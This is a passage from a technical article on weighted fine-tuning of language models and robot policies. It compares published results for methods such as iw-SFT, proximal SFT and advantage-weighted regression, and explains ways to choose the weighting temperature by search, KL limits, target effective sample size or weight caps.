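| AIME 2024 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 66.7 | 63.3 |
| AIME 2025, first paper | – | 60.0 | 53.3 | – |
| MATH-500 | 94.4 | 95.4 | 94.8 | 95.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 60.6 | 63.6 | 64.1 | 60.6 |

The largest gain for iw-SFT over ordinary fine-tuning with extra thinking was three more correct answers out of 30, on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, it solved one problem fewer out of 15, according to the model card that Qin published. Over both competitions, iw-SFT solved 28 of 45 problems and ordinary fine-tuning with extra thinking solved 26, a difference too small to establish an advantage.

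The exact form of the weights is also uncertain. The printed formula clips the logarithm of each token's probability ratio to between 0.2 and 1.8, multiplies it by 0.1 and sums over tokens. Under this formula, every token would raise the weight, and a 1,000-token response would have a weight of at least e²⁰ before any overall cap. The limits make more sense for the ratio itself, since they equal 1 ± 0.8. If they applied to the final weights, the bound derived for min-max scaling would guarantee an effective sample size of at least 36% of the batch.

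### Independent tests and a stricter limit

In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, a different research group (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested iw-SFT on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a larger set of long mathematical solutions. Their own method also multiplies each token's gradient by a probability ratio, but the ratio compares the current model with a recent copy instead of the starting model. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 28% since the last copy, its weight drops to zero, whereas ordinary weight clipping would let the token keep contributing at the cap.

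The table also includes a method from *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), which weights each token by the probability the model currently gives it. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and IFEval tests whether it follows instructions. The AIME scores are averages over 32 attempts.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | TruthfulQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 8.8 | 66.1 | 73.9 |
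| Ordinary, learning rate 2×10⁻⁵ | 22.1 | 23.0 | 63.1 | 54.4 |
| Ordinary, learning rate 5×10⁻⁶ | 21.3 | 22.5 | 66.5 | 68.9 |
| iw-SFT | 17.6 | 20.3 | 63.7 | 43.9 |
| Weight equal to token probability | 10.7 | 10.1 | 54.5 | 47.3 |
| Proximal, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 19.4 | 22.0 | 67.2 | 73.0 |
| Proximal, learning rate 3×10⁻⁶ | 22.5 | 22.9 | 66.6 | 71.3 |

In this test, iw-SFT did worse than ordinary fine-tuning at mathematics and much worse at following instructions. Zhu and colleagues used the published limits of 0.2 and 1.8, but their formula weights each token separately. They don't state the learning rate for iw-SFT, and the results for ordinary fine-tuning show how much that setting can matter.

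*On the Generalization of SFT* also found cases where iw-SFT did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. With Llama-3.2-3B, for example, iw-SFT scored 5.1 on MATH-500, while ordinary fine-tuning scored 8.7. The paper's own method, weighting by token probability, beat ordinary fine-tuning on nearly every reported test. But in experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the same method barely changed the model's AIME scores, lowering one by half a point and raising the other by a little over one point. All three papers found their own method better than the alternatives they tested. Differences in tuning, data or starting model probably explain part of the disagreement.

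Weighting by token probability gives more weight to tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. The 1 − p weights in *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* do roughly the opposite, favouring questions the model often gets wrong. The results conflict, so there is no clear reason to prefer either approach in general.

When Zhu and colleagues removed their limit, the gradients became large and unstable and the test results fluctuated. The 28% limit gave a good balance between stability and performance, but only if the recent copy kept up with training. They also tried comparing the model with its fixed starting point, which limits how far the model can move in total rather than how fast it changes. The AIME 2024 score then reached only 13.0, though instruction following improved slightly, to 76.5.

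Much of the benefit of proximal training may come from slower learning. Lowering the learning rate of ordinary fine-tuning from 2×10⁻⁵ to 5×10⁻⁶ closed more than three quarters of its instruction-following gap with the slower proximal run, while reducing the score on each AIME test by less than one point. Adding a KL divergence penalty to ordinary fine-tuning hardly helped, giving an IFEval score of 55.4.

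The gaps were even larger on other models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 33.5 on IFEval after ordinary fine-tuning and 69.8 with the proximal method. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 50.6 and 88.5, respectively. Zhu and colleagues report no results for ordinary fine-tuning of these models at a lower learning rate, so the effect of the limit cannot be separated from that of the step size.

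The limit may also help later training. After further reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the proximal version averaged 53.3 on six mathematics tests, compared with 52.4 for the ordinary version, although it had started one point behind. On seven tests outside mathematics, it averaged 64.1, compared with 59.9. The proximal version kept its output more varied, which gives reinforcement learning a wider range of responses to select from.

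### Which differences come from the weights?

The published temperatures are easier to compare when expressed in standard deviations of the reward. The figures in the next table assume normally distributed rewards, except for toxicity, where they assume 1.41% of sentences are certainly toxic and the rest are clean. The figures also leave out the first factor in the DAR weights.

| Experiment | Weights | β, in standard deviations | ESS/n | Gain in the target's average reward |
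|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues, toxicity | Exponential | 8.5 | 99% | 0.08σ |
| Hu and colleagues | Exponential | 5 | 96% | 0.20σ |
| Hu and colleagues | Filter above the mean | – | 50% | 0.80σ |
| *Direct Advantage Regression* | Exponential, capped at 20 | 0.05 | 47% | 0.75σ |
| *Direct Advantage Regression* | Best of 4 | – | 25% | 1.03σ |

The fiftyfold gap between β = 0.1, the highest value in the DAR ablation, and β = 5 includes the range from about 0.5 to 2 standard deviations, where exponential weights differ clearly from both imitation and a filter. It therefore doesn't follow from RWR's poor results that graded weights fail on language models, or from DAR's good results that they beat a filter.

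New responses seem to matter more than the exact shape of the weights. In the DAR experiments, switching DPO from fixed human comparisons to new responses compared by AI raised its win rate by 11 points on summarization, 8 on helpfulness and 6 on harmlessness. DAR and best of 4 differed by 0.2, 4.4 and 1.5 points on the same tasks. The switch in DPO also replaced human judges with AI, which may account for some of its improvement.

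Some of DAR's advantage over DPO on new responses may come from better labels. DAR used scores for individual responses, while DPO used direct comparisons between pairs. When the 72-billion-parameter judge scored responses individually, the judge's labels agreed with human preferences 75.0% of the time on summarization, 73.3% on helpfulness and 73.9% on harmlessness. For direct comparisons, agreement was 71.4%, 71.2% and 67.2%.

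The methods also differ in their use of negative examples. PPO, RLOO and DPO can directly lower the probability of poor responses, whereas exponential weights and filters only raise the probability of responses in the data. DAR did at least as well without negative examples, but PPO's poor results weaken that comparison because the paper reports that PPO was very sensitive to its settings. *NFT* adapts supervised training to use the model's own wrong answers instead of discarding them. Testing such a method with and without the wrong answers, on otherwise identical data, would separate the effect of negative examples from the effect of the weights.

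The clearest evidence concerns clipping, because the DAR and proximal experiments each varied the limit within a single method. In both, an intermediate limit worked best, although the two limits do different things. None of the experiments tested normalization this way. Hu and colleagues and *Direct Advantage Regression* both standardized their rewards or advantages without reporting a run on the raw values. The temperatures of Korbak and colleagues show how rewards in very small units can make the weights almost equal, but dividing both the rewards and β by the rewards' standard deviation would leave the weights unchanged.

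## How sensitive are results to the temperature, and how can it be chosen?

Results can be very sensitive to the temperature β or barely change with it, depending largely on where the advantages come from. A value that works on one task is therefore a poor guide to the next. One can search for a good β, or set a limit on how unequal the weights become and derive β from that limit.

### One training step, four sources of advantages

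*Beyond Success Rates* (Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer, 2026) compares four methods for training simulated robots to reach many different goals from recorded data. The methods estimate advantages differently but then train the policy with the same AWR step. GCIQL compares the value of an action with a baseline for the situation. GCIVL uses the rise in estimated value over one step, and QRL uses the fall in estimated distance to the goal. CRL scores how likely an action is to lead to the goal.

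The experiments covered 64 combinations of learning rate and temperature for each method and task, with five random seeds per combination. Learning rates ran from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻². The paper multiplies the advantage by a number between 0 and 30. The temperature β is the inverse of that number, so it ran from infinity (plain imitation) down to 0.033. The weights were capped at 100. In two tasks, a four-legged robot walks through a medium or a large maze (AntMaze-M and AntMaze-L). In the other two, a robot arm moves a cube or rearranges a scene.

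In the table, a setting is "near the best" if its success rate was at least 90% of the method's highest. The last two columns are averages over all 64 settings.

| Task | Method | Best success rate | Settings near the best | ESS/n | Weight on the top 5% of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze-M | CRL | 83% | 66% | 33% | 25% |
| AntMaze-M | QRL | 84% | 59% | 54% | 11% |
| AntMaze-M | GCIQL | 70% | 3% | 14% | 49% |
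| AntMaze-M | GCIVL | 74% | 3% | 47% | 15% |
| AntMaze-L | CRL | 54% | 17% | 33% | 22% |
| AntMaze-L | QRL | 55% | 23% | 60% | 10% |
| AntMaze-L | GCIQL | 24% | 14% | 14% | 52% |
| AntMaze-L | GCIVL | 17% | 2% | 46% | 15% |
| Cube | CRL | 28% | 8% | 43% | 19% |
| Cube | QRL | 18% | 2% | 47% | 15% |
| Cube | GCIQL | 77% | 28% | 16% | 48% |
| Cube | GCIVL | 91% | 56% | 56% | 13% |
| Scene | CRL | 19% | 3% | 45% | 18% |
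| Scene | QRL | 22% | 8% | 47% | 15% |
| Scene | GCIQL | 87% | 47% | 13% | 56% |
| Scene | GCIVL | 73% | 41% | 52% | 14% |

In the medium maze, most of the 64 settings worked for CRL and QRL, but only two came near the best for each of the other methods. On Cube and Scene, more settings worked for the other methods than for CRL and QRL.

How concentrated the weights are does not explain the difference. GCIQL put about half its weight on the top 5% of examples in every task, yet its best success rate ranged from 24% to 87%. Töpperwien and colleagues argue that concentration helps only when the highest-weighted examples are good supervision for the task. In the medium maze, CRL runs with a lower ESS had much higher returns (correlation −0.86). For the other three methods, the correlation was close to zero.

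The CRL correlation may partly reflect a badly trained value network, which could produce advantages close to zero and so give both nearly equal weights and a poor policy. After adjusting for the learning rate, the correlation with success was still −0.81, but the paper makes no causal claim.

The learning rate mattered more than the temperature. On Cube and Scene, it accounted for 55% to 87% of the variation in success in a simple regression, compared with 1% to 3% for the temperature. However, the learning rates covered four orders of magnitude, and the multipliers were spread evenly from 0 to 30, so about 90% of the settings had β below 1/3 and only about two of the 64 had β above 1. The study therefore provides much more evidence about low temperatures than about moderate ones.

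Better value estimates made GCIQL less sensitive to the temperature. When its value network learned from three recorded steps at a time instead of one, the share of settings near the best in the medium maze rose from 3% to 20%, and the best success rate rose from 70% to 79%. A narrow range of good temperatures can therefore indicate poor advantage estimates.

The training procedure also affected these shares. Training ran in four stages, and each stage restarted every setting from the previous stage's best checkpoint. In a check with three seeds and no restarts, the share near the best fell from 36% to 14% for QRL and from 5% to 2% for GCIQL. Without restarts, GCIQL's best settings mostly had multipliers near zero, which is close to plain imitation.

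### Recomputing the weights with other caps and normalizations

Töpperwien and colleagues also recomputed the weights with different caps, without retraining. In the medium maze, raising the cap from 20 to 200 lowered GCIQL's ESS from 18% to 12% and raised the top 5%'s share of the total weight from 36% to 53%. QRL changed proportionally less: its ESS fell from 60% to 50%, and the top 5%'s share rose from 9% to 12%. GCIQL had the most concentrated weights in every task at both caps.

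Normalization had a much larger effect. The next table gives the ESS in the medium maze under four treatments of the advantages. The raw advantages use each setting's own temperature, and the others use β = 1.

| Method | Raw | Standardized | Clipped at three standard deviations, then standardized | Ranks from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRL | 26% | 20% | 34% | 92% |
| GCIQL | 13% | 21% | 29% | 92% |
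| GCIVL | 47% | 21% | 26% | 92% |
| QRL | 53% | 28% | 54% | 92% |

Standardization nearly erased the difference between GCIQL and GCIVL. On Cube, it made QRL's weights the most concentrated, with an ESS of 9%. At β = 1, normally distributed advantages would give an ESS of 37%, but the measured values for standardized advantages on three tasks were between 9% and 36%. Real advantages evidently have heavier tails, so setting β = 1 after standardization does not guarantee any particular ESS. Replacing advantages with their ranks gives an ESS of 92% for every method because ranks depend only on order, as in the formula for quantile rewards. The policies were not retrained, so these tests show how normalization changes the weights but not which normalization performs best.

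### A fixed value found by search

The simplest way to choose β is to train with several values and keep the one with the highest held-out reward. Expressing β in standard deviations of the advantage makes the values comparable across datasets, and 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 cover the range from nearly filtering the data to nearly imitating all of it. Computing ESS takes very little compute, so one can use it to discard values that produce extreme weights before training. The search should also vary the learning rate, because it mattered so much in the goal-reaching study.

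A search has to be repeated for each new task, since the best of Grigsby and Qi's nine variants on one task could be the worst on another. *LAPO* avoided this by using two fixed weights, and its results suggest that the exact ratio between them matters little. Averaged over 12 tasks, its normalized score was 64 with equal weights, 86 with weights of 0.7 for above-average actions and 0.3 for the others, 91 with 0.9 and 0.1, and 85 with 0.99 and 0.01. Most of the benefit came from favouring above-average actions at all. The ratio varied from 2.3 to 99 over the last three settings, and many individual differences were within the error margins.

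### A limit on KL divergence

A second method is to choose the largest acceptable KL divergence, ε, and solve for the β that reaches it. Relative entropy policy search (REPS) does this, and Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018) adapted the idea to neural networks in *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (MPO). They point out that the penalty β is hard to choose directly because rewards and divergences are on unrelated scales. A limit in nats has the same meaning whatever the units of reward. *Relative Entropy Regularized Policy Iteration* (2018) and *SPO* (2024) use a limit for similar reasons.

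For n responses to one prompt, the right β is the one that minimizes the dual function

$$g(\beta) = \beta\,\varepsilon + \beta \log\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp(r_i/\beta)\right).$$

The second term is the exact normalizer in units of reward, the ideal baseline from earlier. The slope of g is ε minus the KL divergence of the weighted responses from the unweighted ones, a result that *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (2026) derives for a more general problem. Minimizing g therefore raises β when the divergence at the current β is above the limit ε and lowers β when it is below. Because g is convex, gradient descent or bisection finds the β at which the divergence equals ε.

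For the batch of eight, a limit of 0.5 nats gives β = 1.07, and a limit of 0.1 nats gives β = 2.7. For normally distributed rewards the solution is β = σ/√(2ε), so multiplying all the rewards by 10 multiplies β by 10 and leaves the weights unchanged.

With many prompts, one can use a single β for all of them or solve for a separate β for each. Abdolmaleki and colleagues compute the logarithm for each state, average over states, and find one β for which the average divergence meets the limit. The policy then changes more in states where the values differ more. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation from Suboptimal Experts* (2020) solves for a separate β in each state, starting from the standard deviation of the sampled values. The policy then changes by the same amount in every state, much as it does with standardization.

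Both versions need several actions per state. *V-MPO* (Song, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2019) has only one, so it uses a single average over all the advantages in a batch. It updates β throughout training because the best value changes. Learning improved substantially when it used only the top half of the advantages. Discarding the bottom half already adds a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from equal weights on the whole batch. The paper's limit excludes this amount because it applies only to the divergence from equal weights on the top half.

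The limit applies only to the target distribution, so the trained model can move much further if it memorizes a few responses over many passes. MPO and V-MPO therefore also limit how far each update moves the model, partly to prevent overfitting. AWR has neither limit, as Furuta and colleagues point out, and the user has to choose β.

### A target effective sample size

A third method is to choose a target ESS and solve for β. Unless all the rewards are equal, ESS always increases with β, so β can be found by bisection, which tests the midpoint of a range, keeps the half that contains the solution, and repeats.

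If the target ESS for the batch of eight is 4, the right β lies between 0.5, where the ESS is 1.7, and 2, where it is 5.9. The midpoint, 1.25, gives 4.24, which is too high, and the next midpoint, 0.875, gives 3.00, which is too low. After a few more steps the search converges to about β = 1.17. The best response then has 42% of the weight, and a model that fits the weights exactly has an average reward of 3.10. The formula for normally distributed rewards gives β = 1.47, which produces an ESS of 4.8 instead of 4, so it is better to compute ESS from the actual weights.

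In *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026) use this method to train robots by imitation. Their weights apply to states and do not depend on reward. They give each recorded state a score, called SCRIM, for how much a small but harmful change to the robot's action there would raise the risk of failure. They standardize the scores, apply a softmax over all the recorded states, and find the temperature by bisection.

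| Task | Target ESS/n | Temperature found | Temperature if scores were normally distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 44.7% | 1.97 | 1.11 |
| Turning a tap | 40.6% | 1.72 | 1.05 |
| Inserting a peg | 69.7% | 3.75 | 1.66 |
| Hammering a nail | 50.0% | 5.62 | 1.20 |

The last column comes from the bell-curve formula. The hammering task needed a temperature almost five times as high as the formula gives, presumably because a few moments, such as lining up the gripper with the handle, score far above the rest. A fixed temperature for standardized scores would therefore have concentrated the weight much more in some tasks than in others.

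Performance depended little on the target. For stacking cubes, the success rate was 87%, 84%, 91% and 87% at targets of about 9%, 25%, 45% and 72%, compared with 68% for equal weights. For turning a tap, it was between 43% and 47% at all four targets, compared with 39% for equal weights. Each figure comes from 100 trials, so the differences between targets could be due to chance, as could the smaller gain over equal weights on the tap.

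Which states received the weight mattered far more. Ciftci and colleagues calibrated several other scores to the same ESS and compared average success over the four tasks. Equal weights gave 48.5% and SCRIM gave 61.5%, but weighting states by how close the gripper was to the object gave 2%. On the two tasks where they varied the ESS target, they used SCRIM's best target for this comparison, which may favour SCRIM slightly but can't explain a gap this large.

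### A limit on the largest weight

The fourth method raises β until no weight exceeds λ times the average. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* applies this method to the tokens within a response, where each token's weight depends on how much its update is expected to raise the reward.

If any weight exceeds the limit at the starting temperature of 1, the search doubles the temperature until all weights are within the limit, then uses 40 bisection steps to approximate the lowest acceptable temperature. This works because the largest weight falls steadily as the temperature rises. By the bound given earlier for clipped weights, λ = 4 also guarantees an ESS of at least 25% of the tokens.

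With Qwen3-14B-Base, limits of 2, 4 and 8 gave win rates of 41.5%, 49.6% and 46.0% on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended instructions. GRPO with equal token weights gave 37.4%. Shuffling the weights among the tokens of each response lowered the win rate from 49.6% to 32.6%, which is worse than with equal weights. Shuffling doesn't change ESS or the largest weight, so in this experiment too, good results depended on which tokens had which weights.

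The next table applies all four methods to the batch of eight, with only an upper limit on the weights in the last row.

| Method | β | ESS | Best response's share | KL divergence (nats) | β if every reward were 10 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed β = 1 | 1 | 3.4 | 47% | 0.55 | 1 (ESS falls to 1.0) |
| KL limit of 0.5 nats | 1.07 | 3.7 | 45% | 0.50 | 10.7 |
| Target ESS of 4 | 1.17 | 4.0 | 42% | 0.43 | 11.7 |
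| Largest weight 4 times the average | 0.93 | 3.2 | 50% | 0.62 | 9.3 |

The three automatic methods adjust to the units of reward, but an outlier can distort their results. With the earlier scoring error, which recorded the best response's reward as 40 instead of 4, a target ESS of 4 raises β from 1.17 to about 22. The misscored response gets 46% of the weight, and the other seven get nearly equal shares. The error is visible only in the jump in β, because ESS still meets its target and the largest share has barely changed.

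### Small groups and tied rewards

Solving for β separately in each group causes problems when the groups are small. With two responses, a target ESS of 1.5 always gives the better one 3.7 times the weight of the other. As with standardization, the size of the reward gap doesn't affect the weights, because β scales with the gap. It is 0.76 if the rewards differ by 1 and 0.00076 if they differ by 0.001. A target of half the group size would be an ESS of 1, which is reached only in the greedy limit.

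When several responses tie for the highest reward, the target ESS can be below the lowest possible ESS. Suppose eight responses have pass-or-fail rewards and the target ESS is 4. If one response passes, it gets 5.9 times the weight of each failure. If three pass, each gets 10.2 times the weight of a failure. If four or more pass, β falls to the bottom of the search range and the failures lose all their weight. The method therefore gives failures the least relative weight on prompts the model usually gets right, regardless of how valuable those examples are.

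A KL limit can fail in the same way. With pass-or-fail rewards and a pass rate of p, the divergence can be at most ln(1/p), so if more than 61% of the responses pass, it cannot reach a limit of 0.5 nats and β falls to zero. If all the rewards are equal, β has no effect on the weights, but minimizing the dual function still drives it to zero. Rounding errors in the rewards could then determine which response gets the weight.

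The simplest remedy is to subtract each prompt's baseline and solve for one β over the whole dataset, or at least over many prompts. A lower bound on β prevents collapse. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* keeps β at 1 or above and sets all the weights to 1 when there are no differences to act on. When it standardizes a group's rewards, it divides by the standard deviation or by half of a scale fixed in advance, whichever is larger, so that small differences in reward stay small.

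### What to record during training

Six measurements help show which setting is at fault: the standard deviation of the advantages, ESS, the share of weight on the top 5% of examples, the fraction of weights at the cap, the KL divergence, and the reward on held-out prompts. If the program chooses β automatically, β should be tracked too. The first four should be computed over the whole dataset as well as each batch, because measurements on a small batch can miss a few dominant examples.

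KL divergence should be measured for both the target and the trained model. The target's divergence is ln n minus the entropy of the normalized weights, so it requires no extra sampling. The trained model's divergence from its starting point can be much larger, and measuring it requires sampling new responses. The held-out reward should come from a different scorer or from people, since the original scorer would repeat its mistakes.

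| Pattern | Setting to change |
|---|---|
| The spread of advantages changes several-fold between datasets or during training, while β stays fixed | Rescaling: divide by one standard deviation for the whole dataset, or let a KL or ESS target set β |
| ESS is above about 95%, and held-out reward is no better than with equal weights | Temperature: check the units of reward, then lower β |
| ESS is a few percent, the top 5% have most of the weight, and held-out loss rises while training loss falls | Temperature: raise β, and make fewer passes over the data |
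| Most of the large weights belong to a few prompts | Baseline: subtract each prompt's expected reward |
| One or two examples dominate, although the other advantages have an ordinary spread | Cap: lower it, and check those examples for scoring errors |
| Many weights are at the cap, and changing β hardly affects ESS | Cap and temperature: raise β for graded weights, or use a filter deliberately |
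| The model's KL divergence and training reward keep rising, but held-out reward stalls or falls | Temperature: raise β, stop earlier, and check the scorer |

The thresholds are rough, and several patterns can appear together. If a large share of the weights is at the cap, it makes sense to check the baseline before the temperature, because a missing baseline can push the weights of even mediocre responses over the cap.

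A control run with the weights shuffled across examples can show whether the rewards are the problem, because it has the same ESS, top share and clipped fraction as the real run. If the real weights do no better than the shuffled ones on held-out prompts, the rewards are not identifying useful examples, and changing the temperature is unlikely to help.
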